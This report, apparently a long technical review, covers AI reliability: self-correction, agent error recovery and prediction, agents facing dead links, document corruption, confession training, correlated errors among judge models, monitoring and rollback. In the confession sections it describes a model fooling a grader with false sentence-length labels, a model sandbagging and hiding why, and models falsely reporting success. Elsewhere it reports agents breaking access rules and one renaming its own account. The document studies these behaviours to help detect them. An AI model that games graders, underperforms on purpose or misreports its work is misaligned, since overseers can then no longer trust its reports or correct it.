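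Reasoning training doesn't remove the risk that a model will change correct answers to wrong ones when it tries to correct itself. Phi-4-reasoning-plus gained 7.3 points on questions about causes. On arithmetic, where it was already 92% accurate, it corrected 27 wrong answers but made 31 correct answers wrong, though many of its reasoning traces had hit a length limit.

The translation tool in the worked example is 98% accurate, above every break-even point in the table. If it re-read all 10,000 weekly outputs and repaired and spoiled them at the DeepSeek model's rates, it would fix about 96 of its 200 errors but spoil about 410 correct translations, leaving more than 500 errors. The example also assumes that the tool's checks catch 60% of errors, which is higher than any repair rate in the table.

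The tool could instead re-read only its 500 least confident outputs, of which 100 are wrong. At the same rates, it would repair 48 and spoil 17, and the weekly total of errors would fall to 169. The rates may differ for low-confidence outputs, however, since a model can be unsure of an answer and still unable to improve it.

Zhang tested such selective revision with a small classifier that uses features of the first answer, such as its confidence, to decide whether to ask for a second. With Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 81% to 72%, but selective revision raised it to 86%. On the questions about causes, revision raised another model's accuracy from 56% to 84%, but using the classifier eliminated the gain. Zhang calls the results for selective revision exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that the test data were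 always separate from the tuning data.

### How often agents recover

After every action, an agent gets new evidence, such as a changed screen or an error message. Duan and colleagues studied how often this is enough for agents to recover without help from a person or another system. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 traces (records of agents' actions) with 1,403 errors. Most traces come from agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 that used desktop applications and browsers. The other 273 come from a web agent built on GPT-5. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers then checked every mark.

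As noted earlier, agents recovered from 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. The web itself may not explain the gap, because the two groups also differed in their agents, tasks and records. Within the desktop tasks, agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of their errors, compared with 60.9% for Kimi K2.5 and 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Most recoveries were quick. The median was two steps in desktop tasks, where the longest took 78, and three steps in web tasks, where the longest took 48. When agents visibly recognised an error, they typically did so within about one step. The time from recognition to repair varied much more.

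The study also found that agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked, though agents that repeated a type of error had not learned to avoid it. But the pattern could also arise because some types of error are easier to recover from.

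Of the 727 traces that contained errors and had a recorded outcome, the share that completed the task was:

| Errors recovered in the trace | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

Traces with partial recovery succeeded no more often than those with none, perhaps because one remaining error can be enough to block a task. Traces with full recovery succeeded 60% of the time, but these figures are correlations. Easier tasks may produce both more recoveries and more successes, so making an agent recover more often would not necessarily raise its completion rate to 60%.

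### Predicting when to step in

Duan and colleagues built ReCoF to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent will recover, so that an operator can judge when to step in. If agents recover from half of their errors without help, stepping in every time wastes effort and may interrupt a recovery already under way, but always waiting leaves the other half unresolved.

ReCoF receives the task and up to five of the agent's latest steps, including its reasoning, actions and screenshots. Several classifiers, trained on past errors and their outcomes, each estimate the probability that the agent will stay stuck. A language model reads the same steps and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent will stay stuck. A formula combines the estimates and the verdict into one probability. Each classifier has a basic weight *w* and an adjustment *v* learned from past cases. Its weight in the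 formula is *w* + *v* when the language model predicts that the agent will stay stuck, and *w* − *v* when it predicts recovery. ReCoF compares the combined probability with a threshold set separately for each agent's model.

On 238 test errors, all from desktop tasks, ReCoF's predictions of whether the agent would recover were right 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. It identified 75% of the errors from which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not recover, 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 59% for Kimi K2.5. About 30% of its warnings concerned errors that the agent would have resolved on its own. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, simply asking the language model for its verdict worked nearly as well. ReCoF scored 1.3 points higher on a combined measure, which is less than the variation between repeated runs.

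The test also gave ReCoF the step at which each error occurred, so in practice something else would have to detect the error first. No one intervened in any of the runs, so the study can't show that following ReCoF's advice completes more tasks. Most of the agents used models from 2025, and newer ones may recover more often. The prediction doesn't include how much harm an error does in the meantime. Waiting two steps is reasonable when an agent has clicked the wrong field, but not when it is about to send a false report.

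### When the way is blocked

Dead links and paywalls test the same three abilities as an agent's own mistakes. The agent has to recognise that retrying won't help, find another legitimate source, or admit that there is none. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) uses 225 requests on simulated websites, each under three conditions. In the first, the link works. In the second, the link fails, but a valid copy or another version of the source exists elsewhere, for example in a web archive. In the third, the link fails and the agent can find at most misleading look-alikes. Different versions of the source and look-alikes contain different answers, so the researchers could trace where an agent's answer came from.

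Thirteen models completed an average of 89.4% of the tasks when the links worked and 43.7% when they didn't. To succeed when the links didn't work, an agent had to decline to answer and correctly identify what was blocking it. The table shows results for these blocked tasks.

| Model | Overall success | Found a valid source when one existed | Reported honestly when none existed | Broke access rules |
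|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 57.8% | 52.0% | 68.4% | 11.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 56.9% | 27.6% | 88.0% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.8% | 48.7% | 78.2% | 7.1% |
| MiniMax-3.1-Flash | 27.1% | 42.7% | 19.1% | 28.7% |
| Average of all 13 | 43.7% | 35.2% | 58.0% | 11.0% |

DeepSeek and Claude Haiku have almost the same overall score, but DeepSeek found more sources, while Claude Haiku was more likely to report when it had found none. An office that acts on the answers might prefer Claude Haiku. MiniMax found sources fairly often but usually failed to report honestly when it had found none. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model found valid sources four times as often as an older 8-billion-parameter one, but its rate of honest reporting was lower (54% versus 62%).

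Liu and colleagues also replayed 180 barriers recorded on real websites. Agents found a valid source in 70% of the recoverable cases, twice the simulated rate, because the simulated search engine was designed to rank look-alikes highly. They also broke access rules more often than in simulation, in 18% of cases. Nobody had told the agents these rules. When the researchers gave DeepSeek the rules and a checklist to use before reporting, its success on blocked simulated tasks rose from 58% to 71%, and its honest reporting rose from 68% to 83%. Some of the failures therefore happened because the agents lacked instructions that an operator can supply.

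### Damage that builds up unseen

An agent that edits a document may get no signal that it has changed something it should have left alone. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) at Microsoft measured this kind of damage with pairs of instructions that cancel out. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back in date order. Perfect editing would reproduce the original ledger, so the researchers can count any difference as damage without needing an answer key.

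The researchers ran ten such round trips, or 20 edits, on documents from 52 professional fields, including recipes, subtitles and computer code. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 damaged about 25% of the content on average, and the average across all 19 models was 50%. Most models handled Python code almost perfectly, but the best model met the researchers' standard of preserving 98% of the content in only 11 fields.

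About 80% of the damage came from a few round trips that each lost at least ten percentage points. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest mostly altered it, which is harder to notice because nothing is missing. Scores after two edits did not reliably predict scores after 20. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both preserved about 91% after two edits, but after 20 GPT-5 had fallen to 48% and Kimi K2.5 to 64%.

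Each edit took place in a new session, and Laban and colleagues did not ask the models to review earlier work. The study therefore measures how errors accumulate when models don't review their work, and a model that compared each version with the original might do much better. Four models scored about six points lower on average when they could read and write files and run code than when they couldn't, though the set-up was basic. Models are improving quickly at this task. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o preserved 15% of the content, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 72%.

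### Training models to confess

A model can report an error even if it can't correct it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train this, which the company tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, it is asked for a "confession", a separate report on that answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A second model scores the report only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

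In one example, a user requested a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of other lengths but labelled them "(12)" and "(18)", which fooled the grading model. In its confession, the model that wrote the letter reported that it had not met the requirement.

The model that scores confessions can make mistakes, so the trained model might learn to deceive it too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that confessing honestly is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. Cheating then earns more reward on the task. But if an honest confession convinces its grader more than 50% of the time, and a false one only 50%, the honest one earns more reward. Admitting to cheating is also simple, because the model can point to what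 it did. In an experiment that used a weak grader for both answers and confessions, the model learned to fool the grader about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly 100% of violations.

That experiment supports the argument in one kind of task, where anyone can check a problem by counting the words once someone points it out. It is less clear whether the argument also holds for misconduct that leaves little evidence.

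### Missed and false confessions

OpenAI reports that, across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average probability that the model broke an instruction and then did not confess was 4.4%. Taken literally, this is a share of all test cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in half of all cases, it would have failed to confess to 8.8% of its misbehaviour.

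Nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. Confessions are therefore much more useful against deliberate shortcuts than against ordinary errors. For example, the tool that misreads the dialect word as "cancelled" would not confess, because it has not detected an error. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about the rules it was asked about and still leave out a problem that nobody asked about.

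They also compared confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to name the instruction it had broken. A test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) was an apparent exception. The model had learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. It often admitted to submitting wrong answers but left out that it had done so to avoid exceeding that score.

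Models can also make the opposite error and confess to something that did not happen. Barak and colleagues found that when there was no misbehaviour, the model usually either correctly denied it or did not mention it, even before training. False reports are a bigger problem when the question is more open. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested whether models could describe their own hidden behaviours, and many of the wrong reports named some other distinctive behaviour. Such a report can be worse than no report because it leads investigators to look for the wrong fault.

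Unless training rewards a model for reporting its failures, how often it does so can depend largely on chance. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The model had already learned to report failed attempts. After training, the 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they reported ranged from 26% to 90%. They falsely reported success in 9% to 28% of failures. For a larger model with 7 billion parameters, the rate of false success reports ranged from 2% to 59%.

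The rate at which the system admitted failure varied from 19% to 85% when the only change was how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding but not the mathematics. Recognising a failure also turned out to be separate from admitting it. Adding a message that the attempt was wrong did not make the system admit failure more consistently, but supplying the opening words of a report had a larger effect.

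Feng and colleagues conclude that training reliably preserves only the behaviour it specifies. They made admissions more consistent by penalising the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour on failed attempts, though the smallest models then solved fewer puzzles. Rewarding admissions would specify the behaviour directly, but they did not test this. The experiments mostly used small models, and the effect may be weaker in commercial systems. Even so, when a supplier replaces a model with a new version of similar accuracy, the operator can't assume that the new version admits its failures as often as the old one did.

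## Independent checks and monitoring

A check from outside the model can catch errors that the model can't find by re-reading its output, if the check uses information the model lacks. For example, a translation tool might write "cancelled" for a dialect word that means "postponed". Re-reading can't help, because the same gap in the tool's knowledge would affect the second reading, but a check against a dictionary of the dialect can catch the error.

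### Kinds of outside check

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rule or format check | A missing number, an impossible date | A wrong statement in the right form |
| Test or tool result | A program that gives a wrong output, a booking that doesn't exist | Errors on inputs that nobody tested |
| Comparison with a source | A claim that conflicts with a dictionary, contract or database | Errors in the source, and claims it doesn't cover |
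| Second model as reviewer | Errors of meaning or logic that no simple rule describes | Errors that both models share |
| Vote among several models | Answers that most of the models reject | Errors that most of the models share |

Rule checks take little compute and give the same verdict every time, but they only catch types of error that somebody foresaw. A reviewing model can catch others, but its verdict is also a model output, so it can pass bad translations and reject good ones. Comparing an answer with a source is reliable only if the source is correct and up to date. If a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, comparing its answer with that procedure will confirm the mistake.

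### What independence means

Two checks are independent if knowing that one missed an error doesn't change the probability that the other missed it too. Building checks separately doesn't guarantee this, because two companies with no contact can still build checks that miss the same errors.

Suppose each check misses a share *m* of errors. Code a miss as 1 and a catch as 0, and let *r* be the correlation between the two checks' codes across all errors. The share of errors that both miss is

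*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

If each check misses 10% of errors (*m* = 0.1), 1% of errors get past both checks at *r* = 0 and 5.5% do at *r* = 0.5. At *r* = 1, 10% get past both, so the second check adds nothing. The second check misses a share *m* + *r*(1 − *m*) of the errors that got past the first, which is 55% at *r* = 0.5.

In the worked example, the translation tool's checks miss 40% of its 200 weekly errors, which leaves 80. Adding another check that also misses 40% would leave 32 errors if the two sets of misses were independent and 56 if they were correlated at *r* = 0.5.

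Misses can be correlated just because some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of all errors are obvious and half are subtle, and each check catches every obvious error but misses 20% of the subtle ones. Each check then misses 10% of errors overall. Even if the checks miss subtle errors independently of each other, 2% of all errors get past both, twice the 1% that the formula gives at *r* = 0.

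### Programs written separately

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority's output counts as correct. If the versions failed independently, the majority would very rarely be wrong. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of whether they do.

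Knight and Leveson gave one specification to students at two universities, who wrote 27 programs and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. A program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

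Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight failed at once. If the failures had been independent, 127 joint failures would have been expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

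The students seem to have made the same mistakes independently, since all the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Some of the mistakes came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

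Faults survived the acceptance tests because they rarely caused a failure. One program used a wrong index in a list of coordinates, which made it fail on 1,297 of the million tests. A set of 200 random tests would have had only a 23% chance of exposing this fault.

Knight and Leveson showed, for one application, that voting may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, but they didn't conclude that voting is useless. It is also hard to show that two particular programs fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify the assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. For example, two independent programs that each fail once in a million runs would fail together once in a trillion, and nobody can run enough tests to confirm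 that.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Changing the programming language made almost no difference. By Shape of Code's count, each language had at least 424 inputs that caused joint failures, so nearly all of these inputs were the same across languages.

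Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average for a group would have been below one.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, while Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults in their study came from the specification. If the specification is the cause, adding more programs that follow it won't remove the problem.

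### Errors that language models share

Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%, but some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even models that erred independently would probably agree more often than that. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

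A model that reviews another's work misses the mistakes they share, because it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that reviewers therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. The reviewers also underestimated stronger models, because they marked down correct answers to questions they would have got wrong.

Voting has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote may also have been less accurate than the best model partly because it gave weaker models equal weight.

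A common way to summarise the loss is the effective number of judges. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *r*, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would be equally uncertain. As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/*r*, so at *r* = 0.39 even a very large panel is equivalent to fewer than three independent judges.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correlation among the models was 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. The panel's vote was 72.0% accurate,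 compared with 71.8% for the best single model, and on two other sets of questions the best model beat the panel.

Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators, and a third of the items came from those the annotators disagreed on most. But Kohli found that differences in difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main set.

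Better models have not solved the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. The table shows results for 400 pairs. "Open models" are small models that anyone can download.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
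|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| These six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from three different companies, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula for two checks gives a similar result. With an error rate of *m* = 0.08 for each check and a correlation of *r* = 0.56 between their errors, both are wrong on 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.6% if they were independent.

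Adding the five open models to the six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges and raised the vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok was still more accurate. The effective number reflects how much the judges' errors overlap, not how accurate the judges are, so maximising it is a poor way to choose a panel.

The high correlation among frontier models' errors has no settled explanation. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the open models, and the correlation barely changed. Wrong labels could be part of the cause, because judges that answer a mislabeled item correctly all appear to make the same error. Randomly flipping up to 10% of labels hardly affected the correlation among the open models, but those models make many real errors. Wrong labels could matter more for GPT, Claude and Grok, which disagreed with an average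 of only 8% of the labels. If 2% of labels were wrong, they could account for a quarter of these three models' apparent errors.

Forecasting errors are even more strongly correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The human range comes from an earlier study, so the comparison is rough. An unexpected event also makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction, whether or not they think alike.

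### Checks that fail for different reasons

Using a different model is often the easiest way to reduce shared errors, and it helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs. Changing the programming language or the prompt mattered much less than changing the model.

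More sophisticated vote counting hasn't helped much either. In Kohli's study, methods that gave better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. Hossain and colleagues built a selector that uses a small set of trusted examples to choose a voting rule. It chose ordinary majority voting on all eight outside data sets.

A check that works differently can be more useful than another good model. Suppose half of the translation tool's errors are wrong numbers and half are wrong words. One check compares numbers and catches 80% of the number errors only, while another uses a dictionary and catches 80% of the word errors only. Each check misses 60% of all errors, but together they miss only 20%. If their misses were independent, they would miss 36% together. The correlation between their misses is −0.67, because each check covers errors the other can't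 detect.

Giving reviewers different evidence can also help them catch errors. A reviewing model that reads only the English translation of a letter can't find an error that reads well in English, and asking three such models doesn't help. A model that also has the original can find some of these errors, and can find more if it has a dialect dictionary. Software checks can also start from different specifications. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which engineers prepared two independent specifications and compared them mathematically before anyone wrote the programs.

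The strongest check is often to test the result directly, such as by running a program on a test case to see whether the output is right, or by looking in the booking system for the reservation. Such checks don't depend on a model's assessment, though someone still has to decide what to test. If the same model writes both a program and its tests, both can contain the same misreading of the task.

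An operator can also treat disagreement between programs as a warning, without taking a vote. Knight and Leveson give the example of the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and backup procedures allowed the flight to continue. On some Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. This approach needs only two versions and a safe fallback, but it can't catch an error that both versions share. In the translation office, the fallback would be a human translator.

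Before relying on a combination of checks, an office can collect a few hundred known errors and count how many each check misses and how many get past all of them. However, known errors are a biased sample. If existing checks caught most of them, those checks will look better than they are.

### Monitoring a system over time

Checks judge individual outputs, while monitoring follows a system for weeks or months and can reveal gradual change. Mishra and colleagues call this kind of deterioration model drift and compare it to rapid ageing. For example, a model that judges the mood of social media posts gets worse as slang changes, even if nobody alters it.

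In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring AI systems in use and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the results into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Reliability falls mostly under functionality (whether the system still works as intended) and operations (whether it provides consistent service).

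A system can do well on operations but badly on functionality, for example by answering every request promptly but incorrectly. This is a particular problem with agents. Wang, Pei and colleagues point out in *Agent System Operations* (2026) that an agent can finish a task without succeeding at it. A coding agent may finish a program that still contains bugs, and ordinary log monitoring can miss such errors because nothing in the logs looks abnormal.

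The NIST work mainly records experts' views and doesn't test monitoring methods against each other. Its participants said that the field lacks trusted standards and that it is often unclear what to measure. They wanted a baseline of normal performance for each system and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. Some also said it was unclear what to do after monitoring finds an anomaly.

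Performance can change for several reasons:

- The inputs change. The translation office starts to receive contracts as well as letters.
- The right answers change. A new law gives an old legal term a different meaning, so a translation that was correct last year is now wrong.
- The system changes. A supplier replaces the model behind the tool, perhaps without telling the office.

An office can detect changes in the inputs without knowing any right answers by comparing recent documents with those from a reference period, for example by length, language, type and vocabulary. With 10,000 documents a week, a statistical test will find differences too small to matter, so the size of a difference is more informative than its statistical significance. This comparison can't detect a change in what a legal term means if the documents look the same.

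To detect a change in the system, the office can run the same set of texts with known translations every week. If the results get worse, the inputs can't be the reason. But this fixed set becomes less representative as the office's real work changes.

### Control charts

A control chart helps separate real changes from ordinary variation. Walter Shewhart developed it for manufacturing in the 1920s. The chart plots one measurement per period, with a centre line at the normal value and limits that the measurement should rarely cross. The limits are usually three standard deviations above and below the centre line.

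In the worked example, the tool's checks catch 120 errors in a normal week. Assume for simplicity that they raise no false alarms. If errors occur independently, the standard deviation of the weekly count is

√(10,000 × 0.012 × 0.988) ≈ 10.9

so the limits are about 87 and 153. If the tool's error rate rose from 2% to 3% and its checks still caught 60% of errors, they would catch about 180, which is well above the upper limit. A rise from 2% to 2.2% would increase the count to only 132. It would then typically take about six months for a week to exceed the limit by chance.

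A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small lasting changes sooner. Every week the office subtracts 126, the midpoint between the normal rate of 120 and the higher rate of 132, from the count and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero if it becomes negative. The total tends to stay near zero at the normal rate but grows by an average of six a week at the higher rate. With an alarm level of 55, the chart would signal after about ten weeks on average.

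Both calculations assume that errors are independent. But a single client may send 300 letters with the same unusual word, and the tool may get all of them wrong. Error counts then vary much more than the formula predicts, and the chart raises false alarms, which can lead operators to ignore it. Limits calculated from the variation in past weeks are safer.

A chart of caught errors can also fail to show the most important changes. If the office starts receiving more letters in the garbled dialect and the checks catch none of the resulting errors, the chart stays flat while the true error rate rises. If a change to the checks makes them worse, the count falls and performance appears to improve.

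### Before the truth is known

All of this is difficult because ground truth is scarce. Rao and colleagues cite research describing correct labels for systems in use as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". An office can still infer some things while it waits for labels.

If confidence scores are well calibrated, the office can use them to estimate the tool's error rate. In the earlier example, the groups at 99.5%, 96% and 80% confidence contained 40, 60 and 100 errors. Suppose that next week 1,000 outputs move from the 99.5% group to the 80% group. The expected number of errors rises from 200 to 35 + 60 + 300 = 395, and the office can calculate this before anyone checks a translation. But the estimate may be wrong just when the office needs it, because unfamiliar documents can make the scores less well calibrated, as in Moon's experiment with questions about obscure subjects.

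Disagreement between two models gives a lower limit on their errors. If they give different delivery dates for the same letter, at least one is wrong. If they disagree on 6% of letters, their error rates for dates must add up to at least 6%, so at least one model has an error rate of 3% or more. Agreement doesn't give an upper limit, because both models may give the same wrong date. A rise in disagreement is a good reason to investigate, but low disagreement is weak evidence that the translations are right.

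The office finds out only later whether some outputs were correct, for example when a customer turns up for an appointment listed as cancelled in the translated letter. To use this information, the office has to know which version of the tool produced the letter and when, and it has to allow for the delay. If half of the errors that ever come to light do so within a month, last month's error count will eventually double, and comparing it with older months' counts before then will make the tool appear to have improved. The office can avoid this mistake by comparing the counts for each month at the same age, such as 30 days after the month ended. This doesn't account for errors that never come to light, which the office can estimate only by checking a random sample of outputs.

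## Containing an error and undoing its effects

Even good checks and monitoring detect some errors only after an output has left the system. If a translated letter wrongly lists an appointment as cancelled, the clinic may have given the slot to somebody else by the time the patient turns up. Containment keeps an error from spreading to other systems, documents or decisions, and recovery restores the correct state afterwards. Most containment has to be in place before the error happens.

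### Limiting how far an error can spread

The simplest way to contain an error is to give a system only the permissions its task requires. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an email assistant that may read messages but not send them. It might still misread a message, but it can't forward a private one to the wrong person. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of agent operations that an agent with more privileges than it needs can turn a wrong output into an unsafe operation. The agent that renamed its own account in the simulated software company could do so only because it had administrator rights.

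Permissions can be too narrow, since an assistant without any access to email is safe but useless. The permissions a task will need are also hard to predict. Patil and colleagues suggest that a model could choose them for many kinds of task, but they expect stronger guarantees when a person works them out beforehand.

A staging area, such as a drafts folder or a copy of a database, holds outputs before they take effect. It lets a person see what an action did before anyone depends on the result. Patil and colleagues argue that people can often judge an action's result more easily than the code that produces it.

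Limits on rate and scale help contain errors that nobody notices at first. Suppose a client submits 300 letters containing the dialect word for "postponed", the translation tool gets all of them wrong, and a reader complains three hours after the first one goes out. A tool that can send 200 letters an hour will have sent all 300 by then, but one limited to 20 an hour will have sent only 60, and the office can hold back the other 240. The lower limit also means that a correct batch of 300 would take 15 hours to send. Developers apply the same idea when they release a new version of a model to a few users first.

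An automatic cut-off stops a system when a measurement crosses a limit, without waiting for a person to decide. The translation tool's checks normally catch about 6 errors in every 500 outputs. If errors are independent, the checks would catch 14 or more in fewer than 1% of batches of that size, so the office could set the tool to stop when they catch 14 in a batch. With 20 batches a week, it would then stop by mistake about once every three months. Like the control chart, though, the cut-off wouldn't respond to errors in the 300 dialect letters if the checks missed them.

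### Stopping and graceful degradation

Once the tool has stopped, the office needs another way to handle urgent letters. It could use an older model for simple texts and send the rest to human translators. Engineers call this graceful degradation, which means giving up some capability to keep the rest.

Whether stopping is safe depends on the surroundings. Turning the signals red was a good response when programs disagreed on the Swedish railways, because a stationary train is usually safe. The Airbus A310 needed backup procedures instead, because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

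Software can also reach a point where stopping is dangerous. Suppose an agent is moving a clinic's appointments to a new booking system. It has shut down the old system and copied half of the records when it detects an error. If it stops there, nobody can look up an appointment. It has to finish the move or restart the old system before it can stop safely.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery from faults that occurred before, during or after a change to an outside system. The recovery methods performed about equally well when the fault came before the change. When a fault interrupted a change with several parts, simple retries and two more careful methods all failed.

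Degraded service can also mislead people who don't know it is degraded. In AgentHeal, Liu and colleagues' test of agents that meet blocked web pages, an agent that can find only a different version of the source the user requested may answer from that version. The answer counts as a success only if the agent declares the substitution. Similarly, a clinic that receives a translation from the older model should know which model produced it, so that it can decide whether to check the dates.

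### Rollback and compensation

A system can recover in two ways from an error that has already had effects. Rollback restores an earlier saved state, as when an office replaces a damaged file with yesterday's copy. A compensating action leaves the original action in place and counteracts its effects, as when a shop refunds a mistaken charge and the customer's statement shows both the charge and the refund.

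*Task-State Governance* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by the kind of recovery they allow. Ticking a box in an unsubmitted form is reversible. Sending an erroneous notification is compensatable, because the agent can follow it with a cancellation. Other actions are irreversible, and the paper recommends that any undo button mark them clearly so users don't assume the button can reverse everything.

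*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a developer can always cut an agent's context (everything it has read and written so far) back to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse what the agent did outside that context. In the simulated company, for example, resetting the agent would not change the account's name back or unsend the question the agent had sent to the wrong person.

Even when an agent has changed nothing outside itself, restoring its earlier state may not help. In Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs, a language model read the traces and judged that restoring the agent to just before the fault would have been enough in 35. In 56, it judged that the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. Nobody reran the agents to test these judgments. The study also provides little evidence about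 outside effects, because in 92 of the runs the agents didn't touch any shared system.

### Reversing a failed step

In 1987, the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem described the saga, a long job split into a series of steps, each with a compensating action that counteracts it. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

Suppose the translation office's agent has to move a patient's appointment from 3 March to 10 March. Before the agent starts, its harness saves a checkpoint of its context and files. The harness then logs each action and the information needed to reverse it.

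| Step | What the harness logs | How to reverse the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the new date in the patient's file | A copy of the old file | Restore the copy |
| 2. Move the appointment in the clinic's booking system | The old and new dates | Move it back |
| 3. Reserve an interpreter for 10 March | The reservation number | Cancel the reservation |
| 4. Email the patient | The address and the text | Send a correction |

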